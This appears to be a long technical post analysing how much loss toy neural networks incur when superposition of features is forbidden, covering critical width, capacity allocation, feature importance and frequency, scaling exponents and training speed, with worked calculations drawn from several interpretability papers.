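| Active features E | Critical width | Loss if forbidden | Loss if allowed | Excess loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 0.0012 | 0.00005 | 0.0012 | 26 |
| 50 | 265 | 0.0060 | 0.0009 | 0.0051 | 6.8 |
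| 100 | 461 | 0.0119 | 0.0031 | 0.0088 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 782 | 0.0236 | 0.0104 | 0.0132 | 2.3 |

*Own calculations from the asymptotic formulas of Guo and colleagues, for n = 10,000 and m = 1,000. Losses are averages per feature, with activations in [0,2].*

When features become ten times rarer, from E = 100 to E = 10, the excess loss falls by a factor of nearly eight and the ratio rises by a factor of nearly seven. The two-feature model shows the same pattern.

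Results from trained networks match the example on the main point. Guo and colleagues trained networks with these values of n and E, and they treat widths of 350 or more as fully representing, so a width of 1,000 is well within that range.

The ratio of 7 is probably somewhat too high, because the formula for wide layers assumes that the noise is small compared with the activations. Here the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.25, while an active feature averages 1. Evaluating the approximation numerically, without this assumption, gives a loss of about 0.0011 and a ratio of about 5.4 (own calculation). Guo and colleagues report that the numerical version slightly overestimates the trained loss at large widths, because training makes large positive noise values less likely than they would be under a Gaussian. The true ratio for their networks should therefore be a little above 5.4.

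The same example gives a rough estimate of how much a better decoder could reduce the loss. A decoder given the set of active features, which only had to estimate their strengths, would have a loss of about 0.0003, roughly a quarter of the ReLU's (own calculation).

### The loss ratio at different widths

Below the critical width, superposition has surprisingly little effect on the loss. Substituting the best r into the formulas of Guo and colleagues gives a loss of about (4p/3)(1 − m/(2m*)), and hence a ratio of

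(1 − m/n) / (1 − m/(2m*))

The ratio is close to 1 in a very narrow layer and rises to about 2 at the critical width, provided m* is much smaller than n (own calculation).

A network can use superposition even when the ratio is near 1. In every network Guo and colleagues trained, the number of represented features was greater than m, and the number per dimension was highest around the critical width. "Partial representation" means only that r is less than n, so r can still exceed m. For example, with E = 50 and m = 100, the formula predicts about 3,800 represented features, or 38 per dimension, yet forbidding superposition would raise the loss by only about 22% (own calculation). The formula probably overstates the number of features at this size, but the small increase in loss has a general explanation. The network still leaves out most features, and those it represents have about half the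 error they would have if it dropped them.

Above the critical width, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the width, as 2m/m* (own calculation). The loss with superposition falls as 1/m, while the loss without it barely changes until m is a sizeable fraction of n.

As m approaches n, both losses and the excess loss go to zero, but the ratio does not return to 1. Once m reaches n/2, opposite pairs guarantee a ratio of at least 1/p − 3/4, which is 199 at p = 0.005. The formula for Gaussian noise gives only 38 at m = n/2 (own calculation). Pairs do better, even though their interference has the same average variance, because it is always negative and comes from a single other feature that is almost never active. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, the noise became more skewed towards negative values as m/n increased, and pairs are the extreme case of this.

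Large trained networks apparently do not reach that extreme. Cowsik and colleagues found that no small group of overlaps dominated in their networks, which is incompatible with features being arranged in pairs. In wide layers, the Gaussian theory may therefore be a better description of the loss that training achieves than of the lowest possible loss, and a ratio measured from trained networks could be several times too low.

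### Compressed sensing

The expression E log(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few linear measurements. If only k of the n numbers are non-zero, about k log(n/k) random measurements are enough. Elhage and colleagues had already noted the link to superposition, where the hidden layer corresponds to the measurements.

Guo and colleagues derived the expression by asking when it is worthwhile to represent every feature, rather than when recovery is possible. Both answers are of the same order in this model, because a single ReLU can separate the features reasonably well only when the layer is about that wide.

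Unlike the toy model, compressed sensing typically searches for the sparsest list that fits the measurements, and with enough measurements it recovers the list exactly. The toy model makes one linear reading and applies a ReLU, so some error always remains. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that more complex decoders are necessary when the exact strengths of features matter. Such a decoder could reduce the loss with superposition to zero above a certain width, which would make the loss ratio infinite. The ratio of 5 to 7 in the worked example is therefore partly a result of the simple decoder.

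### Uneven and clustered firing

Real features are unlikely to be equally common. Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of the five features in their pentagon was active. The other directions moved away from it when it was more common and closer to it when it was rarer. Once it was rare enough, the arrangement switched to the two opposite pairs described earlier.

Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in large networks, where they let the firing probability fall with a feature's rank as a power law, p_i ∝ 1/i^α. With E fixed, a larger α raised the critical width because the network represents the rarest features last. It also lowered the loss because common features receive a larger share of the dimensions and so have less interference. A theory for small differences in frequency predicted the direction of these changes but overestimated their size. The division into represented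 and absent features held only up to an α of about 1. At α = 2, the lengths of the directions varied continuously from common to rare features.

Uneven firing also helps a network without superposition, because the network can keep the most common features. With α = 0.2, the 1,000 most common of 10,000 features account for about 16% of all activity instead of 10%, which lowers the loss by about 6% (own calculation). Since the loss falls both with and without superposition, the drop with superposition does not by itself mean that forbidding it does more harm.

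Features may also fire in clusters, so that some inputs contain many active features and others very few. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clustering while keeping the average number of active features fixed. More clustering raised the critical width, and above that width it raised the loss, because interference is worst on inputs with many active features. The loss with superposition forbidden does not depend on correlations between features, so this kind of clustering makes superposition less valuable. The trend must reverse at the extreme, because if all features always fired together, a single direction could record whether they were active.

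## How does the cost depend on the importance of the features?

The estimates for large layers assumed that all features were equally important. If a few features account for most of the total importance, a network without superposition can give each of them its own dimension, and dropping the rest adds little to the loss. Uneven importance therefore limits how much superposition can reduce the loss. Importance also affects which features share dimensions, but its effect differs from that of firing probability.

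### When importance falls steeply

Suppose all features have the same firing probability and the importance of feature i is proportional to r^i, with r below 1. A network without superposition keeps the first m features. As a share of the loss of a network that stores nothing, its loss is

(r^m − r^n) / (1 − r^n)

Elhage and colleagues used two such series in their first experiments. The share is 16.7% with r = 0.7, 20 features and 5 dimensions, and 12.1% with r = 0.9, 80 features and 20 dimensions (own calculations). In both cases the network drops three quarters of its features, so the share would be 75% if all features were equally important.

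These percentages are upper bounds on what superposition could save, since the loss cannot fall below zero. They hardly depend on n, and they never exceed r^m however many unimportant features are added to the end of the series. But if importance fell more slowly, as 1/i, the share would be 37% for 20 features and 5 dimensions, and it would approach 100% as n grew (own calculation).

In the first series at p = 0.05, the best arrangement of opposite pairs stores the ten most important features in five dimensions. Its loss is 5.3% of the loss with nothing stored, about half from collisions and half from the ten dropped features (own calculation). Forbidding superposition therefore raises the loss by at least 11.5% of the loss with nothing stored, and by at most the bound of 16.7%. This makes the network's loss at least 3.2 times as large. With equal importances, pairs alone would reduce the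 loss by 24% of the loss with nothing stored, more than any arrangement could in this steep series. A steep decline in importance thus limits how much loss is added, but the loss can still grow by a large factor.

The same calculation explains why overlap in the trained networks affected the less important features first. Representing a new feature helps in proportion to its importance, but its collisions also harm the feature whose dimension it shares. The network therefore does best to add the new feature to the dimension of the least important feature that still has its own. In the steep series, the fifth and sixth features should share a dimension once p falls below 0.51, and the fourth and seventh once it falls below 0.37. The first feature should share its dimension with the tenth only below 0.07 (own calculation). Other shapes may shift these thresholds.

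### Dividing a budget of dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general theory, in which a network divides the dimensions of a layer among its features. A feature's capacity, C_i, is the share of a dimension it receives. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is the same quantity as D_i, so it runs from 0 for a feature without a direction to 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others. The capacities add up to at most m.

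If more capacity never makes the loss worse, the network should use its whole budget and give each unit of capacity to the feature where it lowers the loss most. At the optimum, all partly represented features have the same marginal value, meaning that a little extra capacity would lower the loss equally for each. If their marginal values differed, moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal value is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1. It gets no capacity if its marginal value is below this level even at zero capacity.

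Forbidding superposition restricts each feature's capacity to 0 or 1. The total capacity doesn't change, because m orthogonal features also use m units, but the network can no longer split a unit between features. This matters if capacity has diminishing returns, so that half a dimension gives a feature more than half the benefit of a full one. With increasing returns, the network would use capacities of 0 and 1 anyway, so the ban would make no difference.

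### A worked example

To calculate capacities exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used a model whose target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where the inputs x_i are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the m neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results and a bias. They call v_i the importance of feature i, but it enters the squared error as v_i², so we define importance here as I_i = v_i².

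Besides importance, the loss depends only on the kurtosis κ, the average of x_i⁴, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is 3 for a Gaussian. Once the lengths of the directions are optimal, feature i contributes

L_i = (κ − 1) I_i · 2(1 − C_i) / (2 + (κ − 3)C_i)

to the loss (own rearrangement of their formulas). If each input is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, κ = 9/(5p). At p = 0.1 this gives κ = 18, and half a unit of capacity removes 89% of a feature's loss.

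Take four features with importances 4, 1, 1 and 0.04, and two dimensions.

| Importance | Capacity, superposition allowed | Marginal value | Loss | Capacity, superposition forbidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.4 | 1.79 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6.4 | 1.79 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Total | 2 | | 4.26 | 2 | 17.68 |

*Own calculations from the model of Scherlis and colleagues, with p = 0.1.*

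Forbidding superposition raises the loss by 13.4, or a factor of 4.2. All of the increase comes from the two middle features, one of which now gets a whole dimension while the other gets none. The loss on the most important and least important features does not change.

When features are ten times rarer (p = 0.01), all four share dimensions. Their optimal capacities are 0.96, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.09, and forbidding superposition multiplies the loss by 34 (own calculation). Only this ratio is comparable with the earlier storage models, because every input in this model has variance 1. Rarer features are therefore stronger when they appear, and the excess loss grows with rarity instead of shrinking.

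### Sparsity, kurtosis and the range of sharing

Features share dimensions in the quadratic model only if κ is above 3, which for the example inputs means p below 0.6. When p is higher, capacity has increasing returns, so the network gives each of the m most important features a full dimension, and forbidding superposition does not increase the loss. As p falls, features can differ more in importance and still share dimensions. At p = 0.1, the most important of the partly represented features can be up to 72 times as important as the least important. At p = 0.01, the factor is about 8,000 (own calculation).

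Sparsity matters here only because it raises the kurtosis. A feature that is never zero but has heavy tails would have the same effect. A feature with a Laplace distribution, for instance, has a kurtosis of 6, the same as the example's inputs at p = 0.3 (own calculation). Shi and colleagues caution that this threshold comes from one loss and may not apply to other models.

Greater sparsity mainly leads the network to represent unimportant features it would otherwise ignore. In a network with three neurons and six features, five of which have the same v, the sixth feature keeps its own dimension if its v is at least 2.5 times that of the others, however rare the features are. But the value of v below which the network ignores the sixth feature falls towards zero as κ grows.

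In the ReLU storage model, by contrast, even the most important features can share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues trained that model with six features in three dimensions and found features in superposition that were orders of magnitude more important than any other. In both models, networks drop the least important features and share dimensions over a wider range of importance as features become rarer. But capacities change smoothly in the quadratic model, whereas in the ReLU model they often stay near 1/2, the value for pairs of features stored in opposite directions.

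Capacity is also a poor guide to loss in the ReLU model. With uncorrelated features, C_i is the fraction of a feature's variance that the linear reading explains before the ReLU, which is half for each member of an opposite pair. But after the ReLU, the reading is almost exact if the features are rare. The budget theory therefore helps explain which features share dimensions, but how much sharing increases the loss has to be calculated from the model's own loss.

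### Rare important features and common minor ones

Without superposition, a network ranks features by importance times variance. For rare features, this is roughly proportional to I times p, where I is the feature's importance and p is the probability that it is active. A rarer, more important feature can therefore rank equally with a more common, less important one. With superposition, the two features are no longer equivalent.

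Suppose one dimension already stores a feature with I = 1 and p = 0.1. A second feature can be dropped or packed into the same dimension, pointing the opposite way. If the two are independent, packing costs

p_a p_b (I_a + I_b) / 6

where a is the feature already stored and b is the newcomer.

| Second feature | Cost of dropping it | Cost of packing it | Excess loss | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
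| Rare and important (I = 1, p = 0.01) | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 | 9.9 |
| Common and minor (I = 0.1, p = 0.1) | 0.0031 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 1.7 |

*Own calculations, with activations in [0,1] and the loss summed over features.*

Dropping a rare, important feature adds about as much loss as dropping a common, minor one, but forbidding superposition adds more than twice as much loss for the rare, important feature. Superposition helps the common, minor feature less because that feature collides with its partner ten times as often, and more than 90% of the resulting loss falls on the partner, which is ten times as important.

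For rare features, the cost of packing feature b in with feature a, divided by the cost of dropping b, is roughly p_a(1 + I_a/I_b)/2 (own calculation). The probability that b fires cancels, because halving it halves both costs. The ratio therefore depends on how often a fires and how important a is relative to b. If a feature is unimportant whenever it appears, packing it has little advantage over dropping it, unless it can share with a feature that is equally unimportant or very rarely active.

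### Features that fire together

These costs are calculated assuming that features fire independently. Guo and colleagues write the cost of an opposite pair in terms of q, the probability that both features are active at once. For two features of importance 1, the cost becomes q/3. The loss from dropping one of them stays at p/3 − p²/4, because the tied decoder cannot reconstruct a dropped feature from a stored one.

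Correlation also makes the shared direction from Gerraty's network, with both weights at 1/√2, a better option. Its loss is p/3 − q/4 (own calculation). At p = 0.1, the options compare as follows.

| The two features are active | One dropped | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| never together | 0.0308 | 0 | 0.0333 |
| independently | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| always together | 0.0308 | 0.0333 | 0.0083 |

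*Own calculations with zero biases for the stored features. When both are active, their strengths are independent.*

Opposite directions are better when each feature's partner is active in less than 4/7 of that feature's appearances, and the same direction is better above that. At the crossover, forbidding superposition still multiplies the loss by 1.6. Among these arrangements, the ban therefore raises the loss least when features fire together often but not always.

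Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks, which tend to place anticorrelated features in opposite directions. The networks give correlated features orthogonal directions if there is room, and otherwise put them close together. In one case, three pairs of features had to fit into two dimensions, and both members of a pair were always active together. When the features were very rare, the best layout was a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became more common, each pair gradually merged into a single direction.

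In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and most of the overlap was between the sets. Banning superposition only within each set would therefore have little effect on that network.

Width also affects which kind of overlap appears. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs. In networks that stored which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text, related words clustered when the layer had 200 dimensions, and less so at 800. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brought the clusters back at larger widths. Storing each word separately requires vectors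 whose squared lengths add up to nearly the number of stored words, while the best linear arrangement needs a total of only m, the number of dimensions.

The baseline in these experiments is a linear network, which can also overlap correlated features, so they do not measure the cost of forbidding overlap. They do show that a linear network can't stand in for a network without superposition when features are correlated, as it could when they were uncorrelated. For two features that always fire together, a linear network in one dimension reaches the loss of 0.0083 in the table, and an orthogonality constraint would raise it to 0.0308.

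The tied decoder causes much of that increase. A more flexible decoder could store one feature and output 1/2 for the other whenever the first is active. Its loss would also be p/12, or 0.0083 (own calculation), so sharing a direction would have no advantage over dropping a feature. Forbidding superposition can therefore do much less harm for strongly correlated features by the measure of Shi and colleagues, which does not tie the decoder to W, than it does in the tied model.

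### Importance that depends on context

A feature may matter in some situations and not in others. The post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with 20 independent features in 10 dimensions. Half of the features counted towards the loss only in imagined comedies and the other half only in tragedies, although all of them fired equally often in both. The networks stored about 16 to 18 features, as they did when importance was fixed. Features from different halves overlapped no more readily than features from the same half, even though they never mattered at the same time.

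Because the network could not observe the context, and the context was independent of the features, the expected loss is exactly the loss with each importance replaced by its average over contexts (own calculation). An active but irrelevant feature still corrupts the reading of a relevant one.

The result changed when the experimenter set features to zero in contexts where they didn't matter, so that "repetition", for example, became "repetition in a comedy". The networks then stored all 20 features, with no overlap within either half, and reached a lower loss. Ten opposite pairs, each with one feature from comedies and one from tragedies, can in principle store everything without error because the two features in a pair are never active together (own calculation).

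Recoding of this kind turns a common minor feature into a rare important one. If a feature is active in 10% of inputs and matters in 10% of contexts, recoding raises its average importance from 0.1 to 1 and lowers p from 0.1 to 0.01. These are the two cases compared above, so with the same partner, recoding raises the excess loss from 0.0013 to 0.0030, even though the loss from dropping the feature barely changes.

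The recoding in the experiment was done by hand. A trained network would need earlier layers that detect the context, and it might have to split a feature that matters in several contexts into several features. The post suggests that models may recode features this way where they can, but its experiments do not test whether models learn to do so.

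## How does the cost change with width, and how much wider must the network be?

The comparisons so far held the width fixed. A designer who forbids superposition could instead widen the layer until its loss matches that of a narrower network with superposition. This width is the equal-loss width, M.

When all features are equally frequent and important, M follows directly from the loss ratio R. Each dropped feature adds the same loss, so the wider network has to drop R times fewer features:

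n − M = (n − m)/R

In the worked example with 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, and 1,000 dimensions, R was between 5.4 and 7, so the equal-loss width is between about 8,300 and 8,700 dimensions (own calculation). The layer would have to be more than eight times as wide, which is enough to give over 80% of the features their own dimension.

If a few features are much more common than the rest, the wider network can store those first and lose less by dropping the others. M then depends on how quickly the firing probabilities fall with rank.

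### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured how loss depends on width when features differ in frequency. It used the toy model with activations in [0,2], equal importances, a loss summed over features, and an average of one active feature per input (E = 1).

Their larger networks had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. The firing probability p_i fell with rank i either exponentially (as exp(−i/400)), as a power law (1/i^1.2), or linearly (as n − i). Their smaller networks had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, with p_i ∝ 1/i^α and 17 values of the frequency exponent α from 0 to 2.

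Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With enough decay, only about m features kept directions longer than 1/2, which they call weak superposition. When they instead trained networks with a rule that pushed the length of every direction towards 1, nearly all features kept a direction, which they call strong superposition. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses.

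In ideal weak superposition, the network stores the m most frequent features and drops the rest. This is the best orthogonal arrangement when features are equally important.

### The loss from unlearned features

The loss in this ideal case follows from the earlier formula for dropped features. Liu and colleagues simplify it by letting the network output zero for these features instead of their means, which gives

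L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

The simplification matters little here. With 1,000 features, 10 dimensions and α = 1, it makes the loss about 0.2% too high (own calculation).

For a power law with α above 1, replacing the sum with an integral gives

L ∝ m^−(α−1) − n^−(α−1)

When n is large enough, the second term is negligible and the loss falls as m^−(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width then reduces the loss by only 13%. When α is below 1, the features left out make up about 1 − (m/n)^(1−α) of all feature occurrences, so the loss hardly changes until m is a sizeable fraction of n.

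The losses of the networks trained with weight decay closely matched this formula once Liu and colleagues replaced m with the number of features the network had represented. The measured losses were slightly higher than predicted because the networks didn't represent exactly the most frequent features.

We can use the formula to compare the two kinds of network in the larger experiments. The last column of the table uses the exponents that Liu and colleagues fitted under strong superposition, which were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linear frequencies.

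| Firing probability | Occurrences left out at m = 32 | Occurrences left out at m = 1,024 | Fall in loss, superposition forbidden | Fall in loss, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−i/400) | 92% | 8% | 12-fold | 33-fold |
| 1/i^1.2 | 35% | 10% | 3.7-fold | 32-fold |
| n − i | 99% | 81% | 1.2-fold | 22-fold |

*Own calculations for n = 10,240. Both falls are from m = 32 to m = 1,024.*

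The benefit of extra width depends heavily on the data when superposition is forbidden, but when it is allowed, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width in all three cases.

### Why the loss falls as 1/m under strong superposition

The explanation starts from a limit on how small the overlaps can be. Shi and colleagues give a short proof. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The matrix WᵀW has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m equal n/m, which makes it n²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in WᵀW. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves

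Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

There are n(n − 1) terms in this sum, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of this average:

max |W_i·W_j| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. When the number of features n is much larger than the width m, the bound is close to 1/√m, so doubling the width roughly halves the smallest possible average squared overlap, however many features there are.

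Suppose only feature i is active, with value v. The output for another feature j is then ReLU(vW_j·W_i + b_j). If all overlaps and biases shrink by the same factor, these unwanted outputs do too, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by that factor. The small negative biases also distort the active feature's output, and that error shrinks too. The squared errors, and therefore the loss, fall in proportion to the squared overlaps, as 1/m.

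This is a scaling argument, and Liu and colleagues did not solve for the best weights. But in their trained networks, the average squared overlap among features with directions longer than 1 was close to the theoretical minimum. Guo and colleagues found the same in networks where all directions were required to have equal length. When they fixed all directions at random and trained only a shared length and a shared bias, the loss still followed the same trend with width, so the 1/m decline does not require carefully optimized directions.

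It does require a layer wider than the critical width, E log(n/E). With E = 1, this is about 7 for 1,000 features and 9 for 10,240 (own calculation). The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes equal frequencies and many active features. Still, it suggests that nearly all of Liu and colleagues' networks were above the critical width, which may help explain why their power laws were so clean.

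The two groups differ on how the number of active features, E, affects the loss. At α = 1, Liu and colleagues raised E from 1 to about 7.5 and found that the loss grew roughly in proportion, while the exponent for width stayed the same. In Guo and colleagues' formula for wide layers, which applies when many features are active at once, the loss grows almost as E². When only a few are active, much of the interference probably comes from features that are active alone, and the number of such cases grows in proportion to E.

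### When frequencies fall steeply

The loss did not always fall as 1/m. In the smaller networks under strong superposition, it fell roughly as m^−β, with

β = max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The exponent is therefore 1 up to α = 1.5 and then rises to 2 at α = 2.

Liu and colleagues explain the two values by dividing the features into two groups. About m²/2 of the most frequent features have small, nearly equal overlaps and contribute a loss proportional to 1/m. This number is close to m(m + 1)/2, the largest possible number of directions whose overlaps are all equal in size and as small as the Welch bound allows. The remaining features overlap heavily. In the worst case, their contribution is proportional to their total frequency, which falls as m^(−2(α−1)).

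This explains the two exponents but not why the networks showed the larger one. When two such terms are added, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates, so this argument alone would lead us to expect the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever group gives the faster decline, but they describe the maximum rule as an observation and say they cannot predict where the switch occurs.

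Another test weakens the rule for steep distributions. In networks with 50 to 150 dimensions, m²/2 is larger than n = 1,000, so all the features can fit with small overlaps. The exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5. For larger α, it rose only a little and remained below 2(α − 1). An exponent of 1 therefore seems better established than the higher exponents.

### The equal-loss width

The equal-loss width can be estimated from these exponents, though no source makes the comparison. Let the loss be B·m^−β with superposition and A·M^−(α−1) without it. The two are equal when

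M = (A/B)^(1/(α−1)) · m^(β/(α−1))

Ignoring the constants, M grows as m^5 at α = 1.2 and as m² at α = 1.5 or 2 (own inference). If the network with superposition doubled in width, the network without it would need to be 32 times as wide as before in the first case and four times as wide in the other two.

These powers apply only when M is far below n, and the gap must be very large when frequencies fall slowly. The formula for unlearned features contains the term n^−(α−1), which the power law omits. For this term to be less than a tenth of M^−(α−1), n must exceed M by a factor of 10 at α = 2, 100 at α = 1.5 and 100,000 at α = 1.2 (own calculation). With fewer features, the equal-loss width grows more slowly. It can never exceed n, because a layer of width n stores every feature without error.

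Suppose a network with superposition has 4,096 dimensions and, as an illustrative figure, one fifth of the loss of an orthogonal network of the same width.

| Frequency exponent α | Equal-loss width for n = 50,000 | Multiple of 4,096 | Multiple if n were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,800 | 10 | no limit |
| 1 | 30,300 | 7.4 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 27,200 | 6.6 | 3,125 |
| 1.5 | 22,300 | 5.4 | 25 |
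| 2 | 15,400 | 3.8 | 5 |

*Own calculations from the loss due to unlearned features, for an assumed loss ratio of 5.*

With 50,000 features, the required width depends only moderately on α. The very large multiple at α = 1.2 would apply only if there were a practically unlimited number of increasingly rare features. The required width therefore depends as much on the number of features as on how fast their frequencies fall.

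Liu and colleagues found that the frequencies of the word fragments that language models process are close to a power law with α = 1. Under this law, feature i fires with a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the first m of n features account for about (ln m + 0.577)/(ln n + 0.577) of all feature occurrences. With 50,000 features, an orthogonal network with 4,096 dimensions leaves out about 22% of occurrences, and one with 8,192 dimensions leaves out about 16% (own calculation). Doubling the width reduces this loss by 28%, whereas it would halve a loss proportional to 1/m.

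The orthogonal network needs about √(nm) dimensions to halve its loss, or 14,300 in this example. It needs about 26,750 to cut its loss to a quarter, which a network with superposition could do by growing to 16,384 dimensions (own calculations). The network with superposition is likely to have the lower loss already at 4,096 dimensions, so the orthogonal network would have to be wider than these figures to match its loss.

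The result is very different when feature frequencies fall exponentially. With p_i ∝ exp(−i/400), the orthogonal network needs only 277 more dimensions to halve its loss, whatever its current width (own calculation). Going from 512 to 1,024 dimensions cuts its loss 3.6-fold, whereas a 1/m law would only halve it. A network that is allowed superposition can always copy the orthogonal arrangement, so the 1/m law cannot be the best possible at every width for such data. Forbidding superposition therefore hurts performance most when there are many rare features that together account for a large share of activity.

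### Weight decay as a substitute for the constraint

These estimates take the orthogonal loss from a formula. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained with weight decay are a less reliable measure of that loss, because decay is only a penalty. Liu and colleagues compared the overlaps in each of their smaller networks with those of an ideal network that stores exactly the first m features. The closest matches had a decay setting near 0.5, and all of them had α above 1. Weaker decay could leave some superposition in place, while stronger decay removed features that the network had room to store. At the strongest settings, the number of represented features sometimes did not increase with width.

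Decay also shortens the directions that remain, but this distorts the results less than losing whole features does. A feature stored alone with a length of 0.95 is read back at 90% of its true value, which adds about 1% of the loss from dropping it (own calculation). Losing whole features makes forbidding superposition look more harmful than it is, while leftover superposition has the opposite effect.

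In the cases closest to the ideal, Liu and colleagues fitted exponents close to α − 1. This agreement is less informative when α is near 1. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the sum over dropped features falls with width at an average exponent of 0.41 for α = 1.2, 0.61 for α = 1.5 and 1.02 for α = 2 (own calculation). At α = 1.2, a perfect orthogonal network would therefore have about twice the exponent of 0.2 that the limiting law predicts. The fits support the general pattern but cannot confirm the m^5 law.

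The networks with strong superposition were also constrained, because the training rule kept pushing every direction towards length 1. Without this constraint, a network might drop some features or give the most common ones their own dimensions to reach a lower loss. Comparing against the constrained networks therefore tends to underestimate how much forbidding superposition raises the loss at a given width. The constraint could make the exponents either larger or smaller.

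### A second cost, in training steps

All of these losses are measured at the end of training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly networks reach them in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They are a different group from Chen, Lau and colleagues, who studied the polygons. They used 1,024 features with frequencies p_i ∝ 1/i^α, activations in [0,1] and a loss of half the summed squared error. The network had to reproduce each feature multiplied by i^−b, so a positive b made the rarer features less important.

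In the version with superposition, a fixed random matrix compressed the features into m dimensions, and a trainable m × m matrix then processed them. The transpose of the random matrix read them out, followed by a bias and a ReLU. The version without superposition had a full 1,024 dimensions and no bias or ReLU.

Without superposition, each feature learns independently. Gradient descent closes the gap between a feature's weight and its target at a rate proportional to the feature's variance, and hence roughly to p_i. By time t, which Chen and colleagues define as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) features. The remaining loss comes from the rest. If b = 0, those features contribute a total proportional to (t^(1/α))^−(α−1), so

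L ∝ t^−(α−1)/α

This is the same formula as for unlearned features, with the number of features learned so far replacing the width. For general b, the exponent is (α + 2b − 1)/α.

With superposition, the exponent was about 1 in the middle of training, regardless of α, b and the width. At α = 1.1 and b = 0, the formula without superposition gives 0.09. Taken at face value, these exponents imply that halving the loss would require about 2,000 times as much training without superposition, but twice as much with it (own calculation).

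The difference comes from the order of learning. Without superposition, the network learns the features from common to rare. In one example, it had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features while the rest had barely changed. The random matrix mixes common and rare features in every dimension, so the network with superposition improves on all of them at once. Chen and colleagues have a partial theory of why mixing makes learning faster and more uniform, but it does not explain why the exponent is 1. They found that exponent only with the ReLU and bias. Training the compression matrix instead of fixing it gave similar exponents, between 0.99 and 1.08.

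The contrast between 1 and 0.09 exaggerates the difference for a network of this size, because 0.09 is the limit for very many features. Summing the formula over 1,024 features gives a loss that falls by a factor of 2.1 when time increases tenfold, as the number of learned features grows from about 8 to 66. An exponent of 0.09 would give a factor of only 1.2 (own calculation). For the network with superposition, Chen and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant, because its loss eventually stops improving. Its total loss therefore falls more slowly than 1/t as it approaches that constant.

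The experiment shows that a network with superposition can have a lower loss for part of training than a network twice as wide without it. It does not measure excess loss at equal width, because the wider network had room for every feature and would eventually reach zero loss. An orthogonal network with only m dimensions should follow the wider network's loss curve until it has learned m features, at a time of order m^α, and then stop improving (own inference).

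At α = 1.1, the final loss of the networks with superposition fell as m^−1.30, somewhat faster than the 1/m rule predicts. In the limit of very many features, the equal-loss width would then grow as m^13 instead of m^10 (own calculation), because when α is close to 1, a small change in the loss exponent changes this power a lot.

An orthogonal network still takes longer to train when it is widened, because the added dimensions go to rarer features, which take longer to learn. A network at the equal-loss width M needs training time of order M^α to use all its dimensions (own inference). At α = 2, doubling M would quadruple the training time, on top of the extra computation in each step. These estimates assume plain stochastic gradient descent, which Chen and colleagues used. Optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight might let the network learn rare features sooner.

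The penalty in training time also depends on the shape of the frequency distribution, but differently from the penalty in width. When frequencies fall exponentially, Chen and colleagues calculate an exponent of about 1 without superposition, the same as with it. When they fall linearly to zero, the exponent is about 2, so the full-width network without superposition should learn faster. Yet extra width helped the orthogonal network least when frequencies fell linearly. Many features in that case have nearly equal frequencies, so they take a similar time to learn, but each still needs its own dimension.

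## What is the cost when the network must compute rather than store?

All the losses so far measure how well a network copies its input. Layers in real networks also compute new features from old ones, which requires nonlinear neurons. The hidden layer of the storage model had no activation function, so only its number of dimensions mattered. In a layer that computes, each neuron applies its own ReLU, and the question is how many functions a limited number of neurons can compute. Forbidding superposition is stricter here, since it requires each neuron to respond to only one feature.

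### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues studied a network that has to output the absolute value of every feature:

h = ReLU(W_1x)

y′ = ReLU(W_2h + b)

Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on [−1,1]. The loss is the squared error between y′_i and |x_i|, weighted by importance and summed over features. A ReLU network can compute |x| exactly with two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Elhage and colleagues gave the network three features and six neurons, it learned this solution.

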